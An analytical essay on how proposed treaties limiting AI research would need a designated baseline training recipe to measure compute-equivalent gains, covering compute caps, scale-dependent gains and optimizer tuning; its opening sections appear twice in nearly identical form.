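# Designating and Updating the Baseline Training Recipe for Measuring AI Research Gains

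## Why a limit on research gains needs a baseline recipe

A training recipe is the full specification of how developers train an AI model: the structure of the network, the data it learns from, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, and the settings engineers fix before the run starts. Two teams with equal computing power but different recipes produce models of different quality, and better recipes account for a good part of the progress in AI over the past decade. A baseline recipe is one that a regulator chooses as the reference for measuring how much a new method improves training.

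Some proposals to halt or slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, would limit research as well as computing power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) until 2040, in part by slowing research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and stop dangerous research. If a limit on research depends on how much a method improves a model, it needs an agreed baseline to measure the improvement against.

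### Why a compute cap does not hold by itself

The draft treaty's main instrument is a cap on compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

This works only while a given number of operations produces the same level of capability, and that relationship keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a fixed level of capability fall threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which would move it from the edge of the prohibited tier to the unmonitored tier. A cluster of sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in roughly a week. *The Closing Window*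 (Barnett, 2026) gives published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the top of that range, the same reduction would take just over one year.

Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body could anticipate a steady threefold yearly decline and lower its caps to match, but it might get no warning of another jump that large.

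Researchers need chips to test ideas, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study traced the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less than eight H100s' worth of hardware to develop, according to a summary of the study in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). No known detection method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher therefore argues that a durable halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data together.

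In their draft, Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it as the only way to close the route to higher capability that a compute cap leaves open. An empirical objection is that progress under a tight cap might be much slower than in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most of the efficiency gained up to 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with compute. I would not rely too heavily on this objection at the draft's compute limits, though.

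## Why a limit on research gains needs a baseline recipe

A training recipe specifies how developers train an AI model. It covers the network's structure, its training data, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, and the many settings fixed before the run starts. Two teams with equal computing power but different recipes end up with models of different quality, and better recipes account for a good part of the progress in AI over the past decade. A baseline recipe is the one a regulator picks as the reference for measuring how much a new method improves on it.

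Some proposals to halt or slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, would limit research as well as computing power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) until 2040, in part by slowing research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and stop dangerous research. If a limit on research depends on how much a method improves a model, someone has to choose the baseline recipe against which to measure the improvement.

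### Why a compute cap does not hold by itself

The draft treaty mainly relies on a cap on compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

This works only while a given number of operations produces a given level of capability, and that relationship keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a fixed level of capability fall threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, moving it from the edge of the prohibited tier to the unmonitored tier. A cluster of sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in roughly a week. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing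 Window*, gives published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the same change would take just over one year.

Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, according to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That is about two years of ordinary progress from a single idea. A treaty body could anticipate a steady threefold decline and lower its caps to match, but it might get no warning of another jump as large as the transformer.

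Compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even though researchers need chips to test ideas, according to Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The study traced the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, summarizes the study as finding that about half of these innovations took less than eight H100s' worth of hardware to develop, and adds that no known detection method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher therefore argues that a durable halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data together.

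Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it as the only way to stop the progress that a compute cap still allows. One empirical objection is that progress under a tight cap might be much slower than the historical rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that most of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with compute. The objection is weaker at the draft treaty's limits, because 10²⁴ operations is not a small run. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model of early 2025, took only about four times as many.

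### The missing comparator

Article VIII of the draft treaty defines restricted research to include decentralized training, the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and some new training methods for general-purpose systems. A new training method is restricted if it would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce the computational resources ...".

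"Increase" and "reduce" are comparisons, but Article VIII doesn't specify a baseline. It could be the best method in the open literature, the company's own current method, or common practice on the day the treaty took effect or the day of the ruling. A method can dramatically reduce compute compared with one of these and save nothing compared with another. The article also doesn't quantify adverbs such as "dramatically". In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues describe a much wider ban, on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which would cover a lot of ordinary machine learning research that doesn't reduce compute dramatically. They sensibly leave the boundary to a Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories and could modify them, but the division would still need a baseline to measure against.

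An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil defines "algorithmic improvement" without setting a minimum size. The definition covers any advance that leads to "a reduction in the computational resources, data, time, or cost required" to develop advanced AI, or to an improvement in capabilities. A one percent saving therefore qualifies, and so does a method that saves money without reducing the number of operations. This definition also lacks a baseline for comparison, and whether a method helps at all depends on what it is added to. That omission matters less in this treaty because its operative articles cap compute and schedule yearly reviews of the cap, and none of them forbids algorithmic research.

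### Putting a number on a gain

An existing measure, the compute-equivalent gain, could replace the adverbs. It is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match the baseline's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run. They train a model with compute C and the new technique, record its performance, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C.

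Suppose the baseline recipe needs 10²² operations to bring validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text held out from training, down to a given value. A new method reaches the same value with 8 × 10²¹. Then

gain = 10²² ÷ (8 × 10²¹) = 1.25.

The method saves a fifth of the compute, or, seen from under a cap, makes the same budget worth 25 percent more. A regulator could now set a gain threshold, the compute-equivalent gain above which research counts as restricted. At a threshold of 1.2 this method would fall under the restriction; at 1.3 it would not. (For a scale-dependent method, whose gain changes with the amount of compute, the regulator would also have to name the budget at which it takes the reading.)

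The numerator depends entirely on the baseline. Davidson and colleagues note that their measure is relative to a model family, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares each new algorithm with its "status quo" predecessor. This dependence does little harm in a research paper, because readers can see which baseline the researchers chose and discount the result accordingly. Under a legal threshold, the company and the regulator would have opposite incentives when choosing the baseline.

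A rule could test whether a method is new instead of measuring how much it gains. Scher (2026) discusses a similar approach, which combines automated review of code for novel training algorithms with checks that large monitored runs use only methods that are already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A novelty test requires a list of known methods but no training runs. However, it would flag every new method, including useless ones, and it could miss a team that gets a large gain by tuning familiar methods better. The exemption for irrelevant methods would also require measurement, because someone has to show that a method makes no difference.

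Nobody knows a method's gain until someone has run the experiment. A gain threshold therefore works better for deciding whether to publish a method or use it in a larger run than for deciding whether to allow someone to try it.

### What a baseline has to specify

Gundlach and colleagues treat nearly every training choice as part of the "algorithm" under comparison, from the architecture down to the learning-rate schedule. A usable baseline would have to fix at least these:

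- The architecture is the structure of the network: the kinds of layers, their number and width, and the way the model keeps track of word order.
- The optimizer is the algorithm that updates the model's parameters during training. AdamW was long the default, and Muon is a newer rival.
- The data are the texts the model learns from, together with the rules for filtering and mixing them, and the tokenizer is the program that cuts text into the units the model reads.
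- Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how much data goes into one update) and weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters toward zero).
- The scaling rule tells engineers how to change the other choices as the model grows, and above all how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data.
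- The compute range is the span of training budgets over which the regulator has tested the recipe and will accept comparisons.
- Post-training is whatever follows the main run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, and a baseline that includes it must also name the starting model.

The baseline has to be a whole recipe that someone has run, because these entries interact. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a certain number of layers may work well with one learning rate and badly with another. A regulator therefore could not fill in the entries one at a time from a table of sensible defaults.

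It also needs a performance measure. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from fine-tuning a language model on carefully cleaned scientific text at about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and above 67 on mathematics benchmarks. Validation loss behaves more smoothly but is a weaker measure of what a model can do.

### Weak, secret and ageing baselines

The definition of the gain assumes that the baseline is as good as it can be. Davidson and colleagues require compute-optimal training, so that C is the least compute that reaches the given performance. If the regulator's recipe in the example has a poor learning rate, and tuning alone would have cut its compute requirement from 10²² to 8 × 10²¹, then the new method's true gain is 1.0 and the measured 1.25 comes entirely from the regulator's poor tuning. A weak baseline inflates every measured gain, so the limit restricts research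 that makes no advance. The limit also reverses the usual incentive. An academic who wants to publish an impressive result benefits from a weak baseline, while a company that wants to stay below a threshold would prefer a strong one. The company could also tune its own new method badly for the test.

Companies' best recipes are largely secret, which causes a different distortion. Suppose the public baseline needs 10²² operations to reach the target loss, and a company's internal recipe needs 5 × 10²¹. A published method that needs 8 × 10²¹ is no use to the company, yet a threshold of 1.2 over the public baseline would restrict the academics who found it. If the company then cuts its own requirement to 4.8 × 10²¹, the gain is 1.04 over its previous recipe but 2.08 over the public baseline. The regulator could measure each company against its own recipe, but then the same method would be lawful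 in one laboratory and unlawful in another, and the regulator would have to see the recipes. Heim and Koessler raise this problem for effective compute, a related metric that converts better algorithms into equivalent extra operations. Verifying it may require proprietary information, and publishing it could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its rivals.

A frozen baseline also goes out of date. If common practice kept improving threefold a year, it would be 1.25 times as good as the baseline after about eleven weeks. From then on, a method that added nothing to common practice would still measure as a 1.25-fold gain. An effective restriction would slow this improvement but hardly stop it. Replacing the baseline recipe with a newer one, or re-baselining, fixes this problem but can let gains accumulate. With a threshold of 1.3 and a new baseline after every advance, ten successive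 gains of 1.25 would each be legal, and together they would multiply to 9.3. The threshold would then limit the size of each step but not the total gain, unless the regulator also limited how often it re-baselined.

We found no published proposal that designates a baseline recipe. Scher's paper on verification deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would prohibit, and Barnett sets aside the question of exact scope in *The Closing Window*. The draft treaty mentions a whitelist of approved methods for medium-sized training runs, but a whitelist is not a recipe with a measured performance.

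Other proposals regulate quantities that need no baseline. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serving customers and 25 percent to safety work whose code and outputs they publish, while the government tracks the capability of finished models. They chose the publication requirement so that auditors would not have to distinguish safety progress from capabilities progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies report how much compute goes to work with "any positive capabilities effects". They admit that this category is hard to define precisely, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as no one can hide work with large capability effects outside it. Rules like these are easier to audit, but they treat a failed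 experiment and an advance as important as the transformer the same if both used the same number of chips. Heim and Koessler did consider regulating by a relative measure of algorithmic efficiency. They called effective compute highly promising but recommended against using it in regulation for now.

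## How the size of a gain depends on what it is measured against

The gain of 1.25 in the 10²² example came from comparing two recipes at a single level of performance, so it may not be the same in a run a hundred times larger. Some methods give the same gain in larger runs, but the gain from others, including the switch to the Transformer, changes with the size of the run.

### The gain as a function of compute

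Validation loss falls as training compute rises, usually along a simple curve that researchers call a scaling law. For a baseline recipe,

L(C) = E + aC^(−α).

Here C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The coefficient a fixes the height of the curve, and the exponent α fixes how quickly it falls. A new recipe that learns from the same text has the same E but its own coefficient and exponent:

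L(C) = E + a′C^(−α′).

Suppose the baseline run uses compute C, and the new recipe reaches the same loss with compute C′. E cancels, which leaves

aC^(−α) = a′C′^(−α′), and so C′ = (a′/a)^(1/α′) · C^(α/α′).

The gain is C/C′, or

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1−α/α′).

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is a constant, (a/a′)^(1/α), so one measurement at any budget is enough to determine it. If the new recipe's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute for as long as the curves remain accurate. If its exponent is smaller, the gain shrinks with compute, and beyond some budget the new recipe is worse than the baseline.

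### One pair of recipes, two gains

Gundlach and colleagues measured this function for three recipes in a paper they released in November 2025 and later revised. Their oldest recipe trains an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one piece at a time and dominated language modelling before the Transformer arrived in 2017. The Retro Transformer approximates the 2017 design. The Modern Transformer changes four parts of it: the function each unit applies to its input, the normalization steps that keep signals at a stable size, the encoding of word order, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate.

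The team trained all three on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million, so all the models were very small by current standards.

The Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The recipes were the same in both comparisons, but the second used larger runs. The first version of the paper gave gains of 6.3 and 26. The revision raised the lower figure by a quarter, which is as much as the method's whole gain in the 10²² example. The two Transformers had nearly the same exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, and the team treats the gain between them as constant.

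Their fitted curves make a convenient worked case. For the LSTM, a = 39.7 and α = 0.067. For the Modern Transformer, a′ = 86.2 and α′ = 0.093. The formula then gives

f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1−0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28.

A hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute, C, therefore multiplies the gain by about 3.6. One could equally fix the Transformer's compute and calculate how much more an LSTM would need, but this gives a different answer when the exponents differ.

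| Training compute (operations) | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the Modern Transformer uses this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 93 | 540 |
| 10²² | 340 | 3,200 |

Only the top row lies in or near the range of the experiments. The other rows extrapolate the curves, assuming they keep their shape. The two columns would agree if the gain were constant, but they differ almost tenfold at 10²² operations. Gundlach and colleagues define the function by the older recipe's compute, although their projected totals for frontier models match the right-hand column. The right-hand column is also the right one for a compute cap, because the regulator wants to know how much compute the old recipe would need to match a run at the limit. A legal text that said only "the gain at 10²² operations" would not specify which column to use.

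The published coefficients are also less precise than they look. At the two loss levels, they give gains of 6.8 and 25, not 7.9 and 29. Using an LSTM exponent of 0.0667, which rounds to the same 0.067, removes nearly all of the difference. A change in the fourth decimal place therefore changes the gain by 18 percent, enough to determine whether a result meets a threshold of 1.2 or 1.3. Writing the law in terms of C/C₀, where C₀ is a budget that somebody has run, solves this problem. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*.

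### Finished recipes chain, but single techniques may not

When a regulator compares one finished recipe with two references, it gets two gains, and simple arithmetic connects them. At any fixed loss,

C(LSTM)/C(Modern) = C(LSTM)/C(Retro) × C(Retro)/C(Modern).

At a loss of 5.3, the left side is 7.9 and the last factor is 1.33, so the Retro Transformer's gain over the LSTM must be about 5.9. Changing the baseline from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer would divide the gain of every finished recipe by 5.9, and nobody would have to repeat a training run. This conversion holds only at a loss of 5.3. A regulator who measured each gain at 10¹⁶ operations and multiplied the gains together could get the wrong total, because each recipe reaches a different loss with 10¹⁶ operations.

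The same technique can produce different gains when added to different baselines, and arithmetic alone can't predict the difference. If two techniques prevent the same training instability, whichever one engineers add first will account for most of the gain, and the other will add little to a baseline that already includes the first.

Gundlach and colleagues tested for this effect by removing single components from a Modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured a gain of 1.87x from normalizing before each block's computation instead of after it, 1.44x from the newer encoding of word order, and 1.17x from the newer activation function. Multiplying the separate estimates for all the differences between the Retro and Modern Transformers predicts a gain of 3.55x, but the measured gain was 1.33x. For the full change from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, multiplying predicts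 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare the test to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test overstates what the modern engine contributed.

If someone adds the four changes to the Retro Transformer one at a time, the four gains must multiply to 1.33 whatever the order, so at least one change must produce a smaller gain on that baseline than in the removal test. With a gain threshold of 1.4, a regulator who tested by removal would restrict two of the four changes, even though the combined gain from all four is below the threshold.

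I am somewhat suspicious of the size of this shortfall. The 1.33 comes from comparing fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training runs instead, the gain of the Modern over the Retro Transformer is 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

Overlap isn't a general rule, either. Chen and colleagues found that model growth, in which training starts with a shallower network and copies its middle layers partway through, improved two different baselines by about the same factor. They also found a case in which one technique needs another. At their base size, adding extra normalization between blocks of layers barely changed the loss of a plain deep Transformer, from 3.277 to 3.278. Adding it to a Transformer that already fed an early layer's output back in at later points cut the loss from 3.269 to 3.256. Near 10²⁰ operations the contrast was weaker, with gains of roughly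 1.09 on the plain Transformer and 1.14 on the other. Under a strict threshold, a regulator could still pass the technique on the older baseline and restrict it on the newer one.

### Progress of 63 percent a year, or none

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gave the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress before this work. It fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

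Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations behind that number. Their small experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and published results on other techniques accounted for less than another factor of 10. They found most of the remaining progress only when they extended the LSTM and Transformer curves to the compute budgets of real frontier models. The total up to 2023 is a factor of 3,360 in the revised version of the paper and 6,930 in the first. On this account, much of the seemingly steady progress came from two innovations whose benefit grew with compute: the Transformer, and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

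The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. If developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their runs, anyone still measuring against the LSTM would record a further tenfold improvement by 2025, or about 39 percent a year, without any new algorithm.

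The central result of Gundlach and colleagues applies this to current designs. They consider a sequence of Modern Transformers trained with the same recipe but increasing amounts of compute. Each model uses a mixture of experts, a design that divides the network into many parts and activates only a few for any given piece of text. The gain of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 at every compute budget when measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters all the time.

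The 63 percent follows from the difference in exponents. The gain over the LSTM grows with the Transformer's training budget C as C^(α′/α−1), which is C^0.39 with the fitted values. If training compute rises about 3.5-fold a year, the gain rises by a factor of 1.63 a year, even without any new discoveries.

The 0 percent is a doubtful assumption. Gundlach and colleagues took the constant factor of 2 from published comparisons and left experiments on mixtures of experts to later work. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group and found that the gain over dense models rises with compute, to a factor of more than 7 at 10²² operations. They checked the prediction with a model that activates 0.85 billion parameters at a time, which slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained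 on the same trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). That comparison holds the data fixed instead of giving each design its best split between size and data, so it doesn't quite measure compute-equivalent gain as a regulator would define it.

By contrast, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that both designs have the same exponents, so extra experts mainly change the constants. If Tian and colleagues are right, progress against the dense baseline is positive rather than zero. The same models will still show different growth rates against the LSTM and the dense Transformer, because those two references have different exponents.

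### How far to trust the curves

The projections go far beyond the data. Epoch AI's newsletter, discussing the first version, accepted that scale-dependence matters but objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Even the gain of 29 probably involves some extrapolation. The fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach a loss of 4.4. The largest LSTM in the study had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations by the usual estimate.

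Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves their total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Most of the progress still comes from the scale-dependent changes in both cases, so that finding is much more reliable than the total.

The LSTMs may also have had poor settings. Gundlach and colleagues started from a strong 2017 recipe and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. That change alone lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They say a full search at every model size might find LSTMs that scale better. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs.

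Better evidence now exists for current architectures. Chen and colleagues tuned each of their recipes separately and trained models at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. On a set of educational web pages, the exponent was 0.1095 for an ordinary Transformer and 0.1146 for their best growth recipe. This small difference makes the gain grow with compute, from 1.6 at 10²⁰ operations to 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ and a projected 2.7 at 10²⁵. They tested the curve by training a 7.4-billion-parameter growth model at eight times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They didn't train an ordinary Transformer at that budget, so the 1.8 relies on an extrapolated baseline.

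Their tuning experiments show that careless tuning can hide a difference in exponents or exaggerate it. When they trained one of their new architectures with the ordinary Transformer's hyperparameters, its gain stayed constant with scale instead of growing. When they left the learning rate unchanged as models grew, the growth recipes looked better than they should have, because the ordinary Transformer's performance suffered most.

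A regulator could find from the same good runs either that a method's gain depends on scale or that it doesn't, depending on which form of curve its rules require. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that fitting a separate law to each optimizer gave unreliable parameters, and that making all of them share exponents was much more stable. But sharing exponents forces every gain to be constant across scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from the benchmark scores of released models, also assumes that gains don't depend on scale, for lack of data to test it. By contrast, *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) measured exponents of 0.31 and 0.12 for two optimizers in a simplified mathematical model of learning, but leaves open whether anything similar happens in large language models.

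### What this does to a single threshold

Under a rule with the LSTM as its baseline recipe and a gain threshold of 10, a company that trained a Modern Transformer to a loss of 5.3 would have a gain of 7.9, which is below the threshold. If the company ran the same code with more compute and reached a loss of 4.4, its gain would be far above the threshold, and the rule would count the increase as research even though only the compute had changed. Nobody would pick an LSTM today, but any baseline with a smaller exponent than current practice has the same defect.

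The growth recipe of Chen and colleagues shows that the problem also arises with a more plausible baseline. With an ordinary Transformer as the reference and a threshold of 2, the recipe would be lawful at 10²⁰ operations. On their fitted curves, it would cross the threshold at about 10²² operations, where the draft treaty's monitoring also begins. A regulator that tested only small models would therefore approve a method that its rule forbids at the sizes it cares about.

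Gains can also vanish at one compute budget and return at another. The clearest example is the 2022 correction to the rule developers used for dividing extra compute between model size and data. The old rule put most of it into larger models, while the corrected rule, Chinchilla scaling, divides it about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting gain from published scaling laws. The formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ operations, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, 3.4 at 10²² and 9.4 at 2 × 10²³. Someone who ran the test at 10¹⁹ operations would have concluded that the correction didn't help. Other gains shrink as runs grow, as happened with the optimizer Muon in some of Chen's experiments and may happen with some kinds of data filtering.

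Even with a stated range of budgets, the regulator needs a rule for combining the gains measured at different budgets. It could restrict a method if the gain exceeds the threshold anywhere in the range, which is cautious but would also restrict methods that help only small models. Or it could look only at the gain at the compute cap, which matters most for a halt. Measuring that gain directly would require training models at the cap, so in practice the regulator would extrapolate from smaller runs. Extrapolation is less risky here than in the LSTM case, because the exponents of current recipes lie close together and the experiments reach much larger budgets. If Chen's baseline exponent were too low by 0.001, about the largest statistical error they report, the projected gain at 10²⁵ would fall only from 2.7 to about 2.5, though errors in tuning could easily be larger than this statistical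 error.

Scale-dependence is also the basis of the objection that progress under a tight compute cap would be slow even without limits on research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies this using the first version's figures, in which the total gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, the gain over the same years would have been only 155, most of it from the Transformer. If compute keeps growing, however, research limits become harder to enforce, because large runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's compute budgets.

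A cap on compute would change what researchers look for, so the objection may not hold under one, though it is a reasonable inference from the past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have found methods that favor large runs because it kept building larger runs. Under a long-term cap, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Historical rates of progress at fixed compute would then understate progress under the cap. Those gains would at least be cheaper for the regulator to measure, since it could test them at the compute budgets where people would use them.

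## Optimizer experiments and the problem of untuned baselines

A badly tuned baseline can produce a larger apparent gain than a real invention. The best evidence comes from research on optimizers. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the long-standing default. They often report that their optimizer reaches the same loss with half the training.

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter. One, m, follows the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that parameter. The other, v, follows the gradient's square. Leaving out a few details, each training step replaces a parameter w with

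w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives smaller steps to parameters with large or erratic gradients. Muon instead treats each parameter matrix as a whole and rescales the update to have about equal strength in every direction. SOAP, Shampoo and Kron also work on whole matrices, using different methods.

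### Tuning every optimizer equally hard

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, using models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one, two, four and eight times the compute-optimal amount of data under Chinchilla scaling, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Their longest run at the largest size took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate, below the 10²² at which the draft treaty's monitoring would begin.

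For each optimizer, the team started from settings close to those its inventors had published. They tuned one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a fixed grid while holding the others constant, and kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until a full pass changed nothing. For AdamW at 300 million parameters, a longer warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size cut it to 3.263. Judging by their other AdamW results at that size, these two changes together lowered the loss about as much as training on 20 percent more data would have.

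Full searches cost too much on larger models, so the team worked out which hyperparameters need new values as models and datasets grow. AdamW has four of these: learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size. Muon has only the learning rate. For each one, they fitted a formula,

h(N, D) = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. They used the formula to choose settings at 1.2 billion parameters. To check it, they ran a full AdamW search at that size, and the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

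They defined an optimizer's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number that optimizer needs at the same model size. Compute is nearly proportional to tokens when model size is fixed, so this ratio is close to a compute-equivalent gain. It leaves out the extra arithmetic that matrix-based optimizers do at each step, which a good implementation keeps under 10 percent.

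### What was left of the claimed gains

Several papers announcing new optimizers copied their AdamW settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made this recipe up to twice as fast for a model of about 100 million parameters. The best learning rate they found at 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times the copied value. A researcher who kept the old value for AdamW could therefore report a twofold speedup from a new optimizer that was no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

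The first version of the paper introducing MARS, a rival optimizer, had itself reported that AdamW did much better at a higher learning rate. A paper from the developers of the Kimi models reported a twofold gain for Muon, but Wen and colleagues consider its AdamW learning rates notably low, at 0.0008 to 0.0009 for models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. SOAP's inventors tuned AdamW separately and claimed only a 1.4-fold gain. That claim held up best, with measured gains of 1.2- to 1.3-fold at 300 and 520 million parameters.

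Against the tuned AdamW, no other optimizer gained more than a factor of 1.4. The matrix-based optimizers gained about 1.3 on the smaller models, while optimizers that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the compute-optimal data, Muon, SOAP and NAdamW (a close variant of AdamW) all gained about 1.1. Muon's slightly lower loss didn't carry over to ten standard benchmarks, where it averaged 66.98 against AdamW's 67.15.

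Rankings also changed during training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once as they do. Some settings give fast early progress and then stall. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs, which means a regulator could not save compute by stopping both runs early and seeing which is ahead.

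The best optimizer also depends on the amount of training data. Muon did best at up to four times the compute-optimal amount, and SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. SOAP was also ahead of Muon at sixteen times, but the margin was 0.001 at both sizes tested, which is too small to rank the two.

### Whether the gain really shrinks

The figure of 1.1 is based on very small differences in loss. In the longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's loss was 2.748 and AdamW's was 2.752. This gap of 0.004 is barely larger than the tuning tolerance of 0.003, and at that point on the AdamW curve, a loss difference of 0.003 is equivalent to about 7 percent of the data. The extra arithmetic in each Muon step could offset much of Muon's remaining advantage.

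Wen and colleagues also fitted curves that predict Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The published coefficients give losses of about 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. This gap is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits, 0.005 and 0.003, so the result is better read as a prediction of no clear difference.

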